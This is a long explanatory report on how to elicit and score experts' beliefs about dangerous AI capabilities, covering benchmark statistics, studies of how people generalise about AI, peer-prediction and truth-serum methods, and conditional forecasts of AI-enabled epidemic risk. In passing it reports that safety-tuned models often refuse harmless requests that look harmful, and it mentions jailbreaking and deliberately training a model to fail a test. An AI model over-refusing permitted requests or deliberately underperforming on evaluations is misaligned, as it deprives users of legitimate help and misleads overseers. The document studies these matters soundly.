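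| | Difficulty of the test | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.39 | 2.8 |
| Emil | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| Farah | 1.00 | 3.7 |

Emil and Farah nearly agree on how well the test separates capable from incapable models, but Farah thinks the test is much harder than Emil does, so they react very differently to its results. A failure divides Emil's odds that the model is capable by 4.5 and Farah's by about 2. A pass multiplies Emil's odds by 8 and Farah's by 20. In general, a failure is strong evidence against ability when the test is easy, and a pass is strong evidence for ability when the test is hard.

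Analysts use many models' answers to many questions to estimate each model's ability together with each question's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates more able models from less able ones). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. The "correct" answer was usually the safe one, so "ability" meant a tendency to behave safely. A single ability explained only 47% of the variation between models across the benchmarks, while three abilities explained 77%. These were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, so a forecaster who expected a "safe" model to do well on both would usually be wrong.

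Even with this many models, the estimates were unreliable. On one benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of the models to pick the 25 questions that best separated stronger models from weaker ones. In the other half, these questions showed only 28% of the discrimination measured in the first. Adding statistical constraints raised this to 68%. Far fewer models will have taken a new test for a dangerous capability, so experts' likelihoods for that test may be little better than guesses.

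Other analysts combine scores from whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used almost the same formula, with benchmarks in place of questions, to turn 1,324 scores into one capability number for each of 179 models. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5, then among the newest models, at 2.65. These numbers have no natural unit or zero point. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope leaves the predicted scores the same, as does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Forecasters can't meaningfully answer a question such as "How likely is the next model to exceed 3?" unless they know which benchmark scores a 3 implies.

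Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Someone who used the scale to bet on a new and very hard test would therefore tend to price a pass too low.

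Jo and Wilson argue that any score presupposes some theory of capability. Some theories use a list of separate skills rather than a single scale, and the analyst must then decide how the skills combine. Suppose a test involves two skills, a forecaster gives the model an independent 0.5 chance of having each, and luck plays no part. If the test requires both skills, she should expect a pass with probability 0.25, and a failure should lower her credence that the model has each skill to 1/3. If either skill is enough, she should expect a pass with probability 0.75, and a failure should lower her credence in each to zero.

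Jo and Wilson show with real data that this choice matters. They scored seven open AI models using two skill models, and one gave much higher scores for social reasoning than the other. The AI models had done badly at recommending films. Under one skill model, only poor social reasoning could explain this, while under the other, a lack of general knowledge could also explain it.

### What people infer from a single answer

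Forecasters rarely write down a theory of ability, but researchers can study how they generalise by showing them one result and asking about another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and business to logic puzzles.

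For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people didn't change their answers. Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs, so updates are much more common in their data than among random pairs. The model predicted that people would be more likely to revise a belief after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

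If someone sees no connection between a test and a capability, she gives capable and incapable models the same chance of passing, so a − b is zero and the formula for her credence has no solution. We then can't infer her credence in the capability from her price for a bet on that test, even if she names that price honestly. But some unchanged answers in this study may not reflect such a belief. Participants earned a flat $2.50 whatever they answered, so some may just have been saving effort.

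Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight models, all from 2023. Their score gives more weight to a model's wrong answers when mistakes do more harm. Expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569, for someone willing to use a model when at least 50% confident in its answer. When the required confidence was 99%, they matched GPT-4 worst, with a score of 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people who see a few good answers from a large model become overconfident about the rest.

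The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and the expectations came from the small language model's estimates of what people would believe. The score is also not proper, since it reduces to 1 − |r − x| when all mistakes count equally. However, Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with a measure equivalent to the logarithmic score, which is proper, so the choice of formula doesn't seem to explain the result.

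### Using human difficulty to predict AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people generalise about AI by expecting it to struggle with whatever humans find hard. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and defined each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them. Its success was essentially unrelated to human difficulty, and it failed roughly a fifth of both the easy and the hard problems.

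Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on ten of these problems each, and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's success. They paid for accuracy with the binarized scoring rule, but put its details behind a button because reading them can lead people to misreport. For every additional 10% of adults who failed a problem, predicted success fell by 6.5 percentage points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT (slopes of −0.65 and −0.32). Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which was too optimistic for the easy ones and too pessimistic for the hard ones.

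The slope may be smaller for ChatGPT because participants thought it was better at mathematics, and a very able test-taker's success depends less on difficulty. The smaller slope therefore doesn't necessarily show that people only partly apply human difficulty to AI. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope of −0.35 for people, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

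In a second task, participants predicted ChatGPT's success on a hard problem, saw its result on a different problem, and predicted again. A success raised their predictions by an extra 1.6 percentage points for every 10 points of the other problem's human difficulty. A failure lowered them by 0.8 points less for every 10 points. Item response theory implies the same pattern, but participants applied it to human difficulty, which was the wrong measure. They should have been no more surprised when ChatGPT failed a problem that is easy for humans than when it failed a hard one.

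A researcher can easily misread bets from people who think this way. Suppose a forecaster has a fixed opinion of a model and bets on two problems, one that 20% of adults fail and one that 80% fail. With a slope of −0.32, she will price a one-dollar ticket about 19 cents lower for the second problem than for the first. If the researcher knows that both are equally easy for the model, and assumes she knows it too, he will think she has two different opinions of the model.

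ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and later evidence on whether human difficulty predicts AI performance is mixed. *HUME* (2025) compared people with language models on 19 combinations of task and language and found a moderate correlation, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.52 on average. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used item response theory to estimate difficulty for models and found that, on most datasets, these estimates had little or no positive correlation with human measures of difficulty. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgements were wrong.

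Expecting AI to find the same things hard as people do is reasonable for some tasks and badly wrong for others, which affects how accurate a forecast is. To measure the forecaster's belief faithfully, the researcher must work out which measure of difficulty the forecaster is using, whether or not it is a good one.

People also interpret the same results differently depending on who or what they think produced them. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. They attributed the sequences to human forecasters, to AI models predicting share prices, or to dice. Past successes raised expectations most for humans, less for AI and least for dice. After streaks, people strongly expected dice to reverse, but reacted similarly to AI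 and human forecasters. Because the sequences were identical, the differences must have come from what people believed about the source.

### Choices to delegate as evidence of belief

People reveal something about their beliefs when they decide whether to hand a task to an AI system, and researchers can observe such decisions without asking for a probability. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in a further experiment with two sets of mathematics problems:

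| | Success rate of people | Success rate of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue problems (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green problems (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

Participants made 60 choices, 30 from each set. Each time, they gave a problem to either a person or the AI, saw whether their choice succeeded, and earned three cents if it did. At the end they chose who would attempt ten more problems of each colour, with up to $2 at stake. The best choice was to use people for the blue problems and the AI for the green ones.

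Someone who believes in a single scale of ability, and ranks problems by human difficulty, will find it hard to reach that conclusion. If she sees the AI beat people on green problems, she infers that it is more able and expects it to beat them on blue ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux predicted that such people would use the AI for everything or for nothing. They also expected people to reason this way less when the AI seemed less human, so they compared a version called Morgan, which appeared to type its answers, with a "black box" that had no human traits.

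Of the 59 people who dealt with Morgan, 34% used it for both sets, compared with 15% of the 58 who dealt with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black box group. These groups are small. In an earlier sample of about 300 people, the black box also made people less likely to use the AI for both sets, but it didn't lead more of them to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which set was harder for people, so in the later sample they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

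The incentive to get the final decision right was also weak. People who made the best choice would get 14.4 of the 20 problems solved on average, compared with 13.2 if they used the AI for everything. Someone who was only mildly unsure had little reason to think hard about the decision.

A choice to delegate shows only which of two chances a person thinks is higher. If a participant knows how well people do on each set and makes the best choice, the researcher learns that she puts the AI's success rate above 23% on green problems and below 78% on blue ones, which leaves a very wide range. If she is wrong about how well people do, the researcher can't conclude even that. During the 60 rounds, she might also choose the AI just to find out how good it is. If she never chooses it, she will see nothing that could correct a low opinion of it.

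People don't always choose the option they expect to do better. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants could delegate to an AI agent that had learned from their past choices or to one that followed their written instructions. Only 82% picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so a researcher who inferred people's expectations from their choices would have got nearly one in five backwards. Even when a choice matches someone's belief, the belief can be wrong about the AI. Participants who chose the agent that followed instructions believed, on average, that it performed better, but it actually performed worse.

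A bid contains more information than a choice but is harder to interpret. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If we read the bids as probabilities, people expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although they had just seen the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time.

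This doesn't necessarily mean that people ignored what they saw. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their bids also reflected confidence in their own skill and any dislike of risk or effort. A bet on what an attacker could do with a model would be similarly ambiguous, because it also depends on beliefs about the attacker.

Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the errors came on simple or complex diagrams. They expected errors on simple diagrams to count against the AI more, as in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, but the bids barely differed, at 23 and 25 cents. In a survey about how useful AI is, however, errors on simple diagrams did lower people's opinions more. A researcher could therefore conclude that people care which tasks an AI gets wrong, or that they don't, depending on the measure.

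Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured both beliefs and choices. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI, whose accuracy varied by task, for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. People carried their opinions from one task to the next. If someone finished a task believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate, they started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had similarly found that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This carryover seems to conflict with the unchanged answers that Vafa and colleagues recorded, but participants in that study had seen only one answer from a model, while those in the 2026 study had worked with the AI for many rounds.

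Whether people relied on the AI depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. It is less clear whether confidence in their own ability also mattered. Biswas and colleagues report in their abstract that greater self-confidence reduced reliance among people with the same belief about the AI, but in their introduction that self-confidence had no effect once they accounted for those beliefs.

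Participants also changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes's rule requires. If people update as little about dangerous capabilities, their reactions to test results will be a poor guide to how likely they think capable and incapable models are to pass. After a pass, Emil's credence should rise from 0.30 to 0.77, but with half the change it would reach only 0.54. After a failure, it would fall to 0.19 instead of 0.09. Someone who started with the same credence and updated perfectly, but gave a capable model a 0.555 chance of passing and an incapable one 0.205, would pay the same 0.31 for a bet on a pass and change their credence by the same amounts. The researcher therefore couldn't tell whether Emil updates too little or has less trust in the test. To find out, the researcher could offer Emil a bet that a model already known to have the capability will pass. Emil would pay 0.80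 if he updates too little, and about 0.56 if he has less trust in the test.

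## Scoring beliefs when the truth is noisy or never observed

So far the researcher has asked forecasters for prices and inferred their credences in the capability from those prices. He could instead ask for the credences directly. An ordinary scoring rule would pay a forecaster according to how close her report came to the truth, but the researcher never learns whether the model has the capability. He needs a substitute for the truth, such as a test result with known error rates or other people's answers.

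### Scoring a report against an unreliable test

In the first example, where a capable model passes with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.1, the researcher can use the unbiased estimate that Azrieli and colleagues require: 9/7 (about 1.29) for a pass and −1/7 (about −0.14) for a failure. For any test that capable models pass with probability a and incapable ones with probability b, he finds the weights u for a pass and v for a failure by making them average 1 in the first case and 0 in the second:

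au + (1 − a)v = 1

bu + (1 − b)v = 0.

The solution is u = (1 − b)/(a − b) and v = −b/(a − b).

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, turn such weights into payments. Let S(r, 1) be the score that a report r would earn if the model were capable, and S(r, 0) the score if it were not. Writing w for the weight on the result that occurred, the researcher pays

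wS(r, 1) + (1 − w)S(r, 0).

Whether or not the model is capable, this averages out to the score the forecaster would have earned against the truth. If S is proper, she therefore does best to report her credence. With the quadratic score, the payment is 1 − w + 2wr − r². For someone with a credence of 0.3, three possible reports compare as follows:

| Report | Payment after a pass | Payment after a failure | Expected payment |
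|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.04 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Weaker tests need larger payments. If a capable model passes with probability 0.15 and an incapable one with probability 0.10, the weights are 18 and −2, and the payments run from −17 to 18. If the researcher then adds a fixed sum and scales the payments down to fit between $0 and $100, a forecaster who misreports her credence by 0.1 loses three cents on average. She would lose 64 cents with the stronger test, and a dollar if the researcher could observe the capability.

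The weights must also match what the forecaster believes about the test. If the researcher's likelihoods are a and b and the forecaster gives a pass probability q, her best report is (q − b)/(a − b), the same formula he used to convert prices into credences. Dora, Emil and Farah had credences of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 in the capability, but all expected a pass with probability 0.31. Under weights of 9/7 and −1/7, the best report for all three is 0.30. Asking for the credence directly helps the researcher only if he already knows how the forecaster thinks the test works.

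Small mistakes about the error rates matter much more when the test is weak. Suppose the forecaster's credence is 0.3, and she thinks an incapable model passes with probability 0.12, while the researcher assumes 0.10. Her best report is then 0.32 with the stronger test and 0.58 with the weaker one.

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates when there is no test, using many people's answers about many claims. A randomly chosen person's answer serves as the noisy signal. Suppose that 40% of the claims are true, and that people say "yes" to 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. One person then says "yes" to 38% of the claims, two people both do so for 26%, and three people all do so for 21%. From these three figures the researcher can work out the share of true claims and both error rates, provided he knows whether most claims are true. (Without that fact, he couldn't rule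 out that everyone was reversing their answers.)

The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent given the truth. If everyone has read the same misleading report and gives the same answers, all three figures will be 38%, and the researcher will calculate that nobody makes mistakes. Experts on AI models often rely on the same few published evaluations, so this is a serious risk.

When Liu and Chen tried the method on a forecasting competition with known outcomes, the surrogate scores came close to the participants' true average scores. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that applied the method to judgements about scientific claims and gave more weight to people with higher surrogate scores. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether those people were the best experts without knowing the truth.

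### Peer prediction

The other methods all pay people according to what their peers say, and one example works for all of them. An official wants to know which members of a large panel of experts have a credence above 0.33 that a model is capable, since a delay was worthwhile above that level. Each expert starts with a credence of 0.3 and examines the model privately. She sees what look like warning signs with probability 0.35 if the model is capable and 0.05 if it isn't. Her credence rises to 0.75 if she sees them and falls to 0.23 if she doesn't, so only experts who see them should answer "yes".

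What she sees also changes what she expects the others to say. If she thinks they will answer honestly, she should expect about 28% of them to say "yes" when she notices signs (0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.05), and about 12% when she doesn't.

In *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the official makes this calculation for the expert. He forecasts the probability that another randomly chosen expert will say "yes", entering 0.28 if she answers "yes" and 0.12 if she answers "no". He then pays her a proper score on that forecast. With the quadratic score, an expert who noticed signs expects a score of 0.80 if she answers "yes" and 0.78 if she answers "no". Honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no expert expects to gain by changing her answer if the others keep theirs. The official must know the experts' starting credence and both probabilities of noticing signs,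 and all the experts must share these beliefs.

Experts can earn more by lying together. Honest experts average 0.88, but each earns 0.99 if they all say "no" regardless of what they saw. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online participants played a simple version repeatedly and could see what each outcome would pay. They soon settled on untruthful answers that paid more, while people on a flat fee reported more truthfully. The experiment favoured the flat fee because collusion was easy and telling the truth took no effort. In a real assessment, experts might need a reward to examine the model carefully.

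### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, doesn't require the official to know what the experts believed beforehand. Each expert gives her own answer and predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. Her answer earns

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, and she earns a separate score for the accuracy of her prediction. The formula rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In the example, the answers would score:

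| | Actual share of "yes" | Average prediction | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is capable | 35% | 16% | 0.79 | −0.24 |
| Model is not capable | 5% | 12% | −0.90 | 0.08 |

An expert who noticed signs expects "yes" to score 0.37 and "no" to score −0.16, even though she thinks most of the panel will disagree with her. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, that they start from the same beliefs, and that those who give the same answer make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, admit that predictions vary considerably among like-minded people.

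They tested the method by showing 133 people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asking which ones they recognised. Some participants also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The highest-scoring third of participants in the truth serum groups won $25, as did a random third in the other groups.

| | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|---|
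| No special incentive | 58% | 20% |
| Ten cents per item | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Truth serum and ten cents per item | 57% | 14% |

The truth serum removed the effect of the bribe, but some false answers remained, and these seem to have been sincere. In a second experiment, 54% of the people paid according to the truth serum claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because it resembles "interjection".

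It is less clear that the formula made people honest. Weaver and Prelec had told participants that the scoring rewarded truthful answers and that an MIT professor had invented it. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 people to toss coins and report the results, paying a cent for each reported head. Honest reports would have averaged 50% tails. A similar announcement raised the share of reported tails from 43% to 47%. In another experiment, with dice, people who could see the scores were not significantly more honest than people who only read the announcement.

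Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and considers it effective but possibly deceptive, because honesty maximises a person's expected score only if others are honest too. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, among the people who earned ten cents per item without the truth serum, claiming to know invented items would have scored better than denying it. The best evidence for the formula itself comes from 27 people who received truth serum payments without any explanation. They claimed to know fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they may have learned from the payments. Overall, they claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for people who had heard the explanation.

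### Bayesian markets

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the predictions with a simple trade. An asset pays the share of people who answer "yes". After everyone has answered, the organiser draws a random price at which those who said "yes" may buy the asset and those who said "no" may sell it. The organiser trades with one side only if most of the other side also wants to trade.

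Suppose the price is 0.20. Experts who noticed signs expect the asset to pay about 0.28, so they buy, and the others expect about 0.12, so they sell. If an expert who noticed signs answered "no", she could only sell, and she would want to sell only above 0.28. But nobody wants to buy at those prices, so the organiser refuses to trade and she earns nothing by lying. Experts can't profit by agreeing to give the same answer either, because there would be nobody to trade with.

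Like Prelec, Baillon assumes that people start with the same beliefs, though the method tolerates some differences. It fails for people who see themselves as fundamentally different from others and expect them to answer the opposite way. It also handles only yes-or-no questions. Lehmann gives the example of asking whether the probability of a major crisis caused by AI this century is at least x%. Eliciting a precise credence might take a hundred such questions, but an official who needs to know only whether a credence is above 0.05 or 0.33 could ask just two, preferably of separate groups, since linked markets can distort the incentives.

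*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) proposes a simpler variant, in which people bet on whether "yes" answers will be more or less common than expected beforehand. According to Lehmann, this was tested with participants who had to work for clues about which of two boxes was the right one. They gathered more clues under peer betting than for a flat fee, but fewer than when they were paid for being right. In another study, a Bayesian market made people no more truthful than a flat fee did. Lehmann concludes from the whole literature that the evidence is too "sparse and weak" to recommend any of these methods yet.

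### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for eliciting a number instead of a yes or no. The researcher divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If the other group's median credence in a capability is 0.25, a forecaster who reports 0.30 has a squared error of 0.0025, and one who reports 0.45 has 0.04. The researcher can pay immediately, so the method works even for questions about extinction, where nobody could collect on a bet.

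The method assumes that each forecaster's best estimate of the truth is also her best guess at the other group's median. Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters could instead agree on an answer that takes no research. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. If they all said zero, none of them would gain by changing her answer alone. But if they know that one of them will always do serious research, and that such research leads everyone to the same figure, the others must do it too in order to win. The second condition is doubtful for dangerous capabilities, since the chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 had all worked with the model and still disagreed sharply.

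Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures and oil prices, about three and a half weeks ahead. Participants scored against a panel of 17 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament) were about as accurate as those scored against the outcomes. On a standardised measure where lower is better, their median errors were −0.52 and −0.53 respectively, compared with −0.34 for people whose pay did not depend on accuracy. When the researchers assessed the whole range of each forecast rather than just its midpoint, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes.

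This is encouraging, but participants were predicting the judgments of a panel they had good reason to think knew better than they did. Lehmann points out that people might behave differently if they had to predict a group no more skilled than their own. The experiment measured accuracy, so it also doesn't show whether participants reported what they believed. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' median estimates were similar, but nobody could check them against the truth.

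*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for forecasts of catastrophes that could end humanity. Lehmann reports some support for using peers' forecasts when events are rare, as these are. Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as scoring them against outcomes did.

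### When the minority is right

Paying people to match their peers can lead them to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster's credence in a capability is 0.30, but she expects the other group's median to be 0.10. If she cares only about the prize, she reports 0.10. Karger and colleagues assume that she also cares about the truth, so her report is a weighted average of the two numbers. If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, she reports 0.14, and an official would wrongly conclude that she and the other group closely agree.

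Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, and that large teams usually discover the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But one person's discovery won't move the median unless she persuades her teammates. The chance of discovery may also be much lower for a developer's confidential results. At 1% per person, the other team would miss the fact 61% of the time.

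Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* defends the method by arguing that the truth is the natural answer to settle on if people expect each other to aim for accuracy. For AI risk, however, the median from a well-known survey could be just as natural an answer and much easier to find.

The truth serum and Bayesian markets answer the objection better because they can reward the minority. In the panel example, most experts say "no" even when the model is capable, but "yes" then scores higher because it is more common than predicted. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) uses the same idea to decide whom to believe. At a price of 0.20, buyers profit if 35% say "yes", and sellers profit if only 5% do. An official who sides with whoever made money is right in both cases, but one who follows the majority misses the danger whenever the model is capable. Baillon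 and colleagues report that following the money also did better in their data.

These methods reward a minority for honesty only if its members expect their answer to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts. Suppose one expert discovers that the usual examination can't detect the capability at all. Her credence that the model is capable is 0.75, but she expects only 5% of the panel to say "yes" whether or not the model is capable. The others predict about 12%, so under the truth serum she would expect to score −0.90 for an honest "yes" and 0.08 for a false "no". In a Bayesian market she would want to sell, and would have to answer "no" to do so. Surrogate scoring also fails if its test can't detect the capability either, because she expects the model to fail and would score best by reporting a credence near zero.

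A researcher can reduce the damage by asking each forecaster for two numbers, her own credence and her prediction of the others' median, and paying only for the accuracy of the second. The payment then gives her no incentive to report her own credence honestly, but it also gives her no financial reason to shift it towards the consensus. If she gives 0.75 for herself and 0.10 for the group, the researcher can ask her why she expects to differ from the others.

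## Expert forecasts of evaluations and of the danger they signal

Officials worry about hidden capabilities because they could lead to observable harm. Nobody can check directly whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, but by the end of 2028 it will be clear whether a large epidemic broke out that year, even if scientists still disagree about its origin. A researcher can therefore ask a forecaster two questions about observable events: what a test will show, and how likely the harm is if the test shows that. The second answer is a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event assuming another has occurred.

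### The weight a forecaster gives to a test

Write q for a forecaster's credence that the model will pass, h₁ for her credence in the harm if it passes, and h₀ for her credence in the harm if it fails. Her credence in the harm today, h, must then satisfy

h = qh₁ + (1 − q)h₀.

The *coherence condition* is that the chance of a pass followed by the harm and the chance of a failure followed by the harm must add up to the total chance of the harm. If the test has more than two possible results, the sum has one term for each result.

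Emil, from the earlier example, has a credence of 0.30 in the capability and expects a pass with probability 0.31. Suppose he puts the annual risk of some catastrophe at 0.2% if the model lacks the capability and 1.2% if it has it, so his overall estimate today is 0.50%. A pass would raise his credence in the capability to 0.77 and his risk estimate to 0.97%. A failure would lower his risk estimate to 0.29%. The condition holds, since 0.31 × 0.97% + 0.69 × 0.29% is 0.50%.

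The gap between h₁ and h₀ shows how much weight a forecaster gives to the test as a sign of danger. If the two are equal, she thinks the result has no bearing on whether the harm occurs. By Bayes's rule, the ratio h₁/h equals the probability she gives to a pass if the harm occurs, divided by the probability she gives to a pass overall. Emil's ratio is about 1.9.

However, this weight doesn't reveal a forecaster's credence in the capability. Dora's credence is only 0.10, but if she put the risk at 0.23% without the capability and 2.95% with it, she would give the same answers as Emil: a 0.31 probability of a pass, and a risk of 0.97% after a pass or 0.29% after a fail. Emil thinks the capability is fairly likely and moderately dangerous, while Dora thinks it is unlikely and very dangerous. This difference matters to a researcher who wants to know what they believe about the model, though not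 to an official who cares only about the total risk.

The coherence condition lets a researcher check a forecaster's answers for consistency, which he can't do if he asks for only a single number. Her figure for today must lie between h₀ and h₁, and she can't expect, on average, to revise it in a particular direction. Emil sees a 31% chance that his figure will rise by 0.47 points and a 69% chance that it will fall by 0.21, so the expected rise and fall cancel out. If a forecaster says that the risk is 0.3% today, that a pass would make it 1.5%, and that a pass is as likely as not, her three answers are inconsistent.

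Rewarding honest answers is harder. The researcher can pay for a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true, and otherwise has to cancel the payment, as a betting market would refund the stakes. The incentive is also weak because the probabilities are tiny. Under the quadratic score, someone who believes the risk is 0.3% but reports 1.5% expects to lose only about a seventieth of a cent per dollar of the maximum payment. Panels like the ones below therefore depend mostly on their members' willingness to think hard and answer honestly.

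A conditional forecast also includes dangers that accompany a test result, whether or not the result causes them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, if a model passes a biology test, AI has probably advanced in many other ways too, and h₁ includes the dangers of all those advances. Training the model to fail the test would not remove those dangers.

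### An epidemic forecast and a written test

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked for the same risk under thirteen hypothetical results for AI models. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test on troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

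The forecast assumed that AI would reach this level in the first quarter of 2026, though most of the experts expected it to take until after 2030. Their forecast prompted Williams and colleagues to test current models. OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study.

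Someone who gave both median figures and met the coherence condition must have thought a match by early 2026 was at most 20% likely. If she had thought it more likely, her 1.5% risk of an epidemic given a match would make the chance of a match followed by an epidemic higher than her 0.3% total.

| Her chance of a match by early 2026 | Risk she must assign if there is no match |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% |
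| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0% |

So the figures fit the experts' view that a match was years away. But this check treats the medians as if they were one person's forecasts. The medians can fail the condition even if every panel member's own forecasts satisfy it. Suppose three people think a pass is as likely as not. The first puts the risk at 1% whatever happens, the second at 3% after a pass and zero after a failure, and the third at 5% after a pass and 1% after a failure. Their figures for today are then 1%, 1.5% and 3%. The median conditional forecasts of 3% and 1% average 2%, but the median for today is 1.5%. To test coherence properly, a researcher has to do the calculation separately for each person.

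An expert who gave these answers need not have raised her estimate to 1.5% when she heard about o3, because she also learned which model had matched the virologists and could see what else it could and couldn't do. Suppose she had thought that a model able to match them would have a 90% chance of being broadly good at biology, with a risk of 1.6%, and a 10% chance of being good mainly at written questions, with a risk of 0.6%. That averages 1.5%. If she then judged that o3 had only a 20% chance of being broadly good at biology, her estimate should be 0.8%. People who expect a result to take many years may picture a much more impressive model than the one that achieves it, in which case their conditional forecasts apply to a situation that hasn't yet occurred.

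The forecasts also depended on which safeguards the experts assumed. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. An official who uses the 1.5% figure after such measures are in place will therefore probably overstate the experts' estimate of the risk.

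### A trial with novices

A written test measures what a model knows, but officials also want to know how much the model helps a person. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to measure that help (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a set of laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

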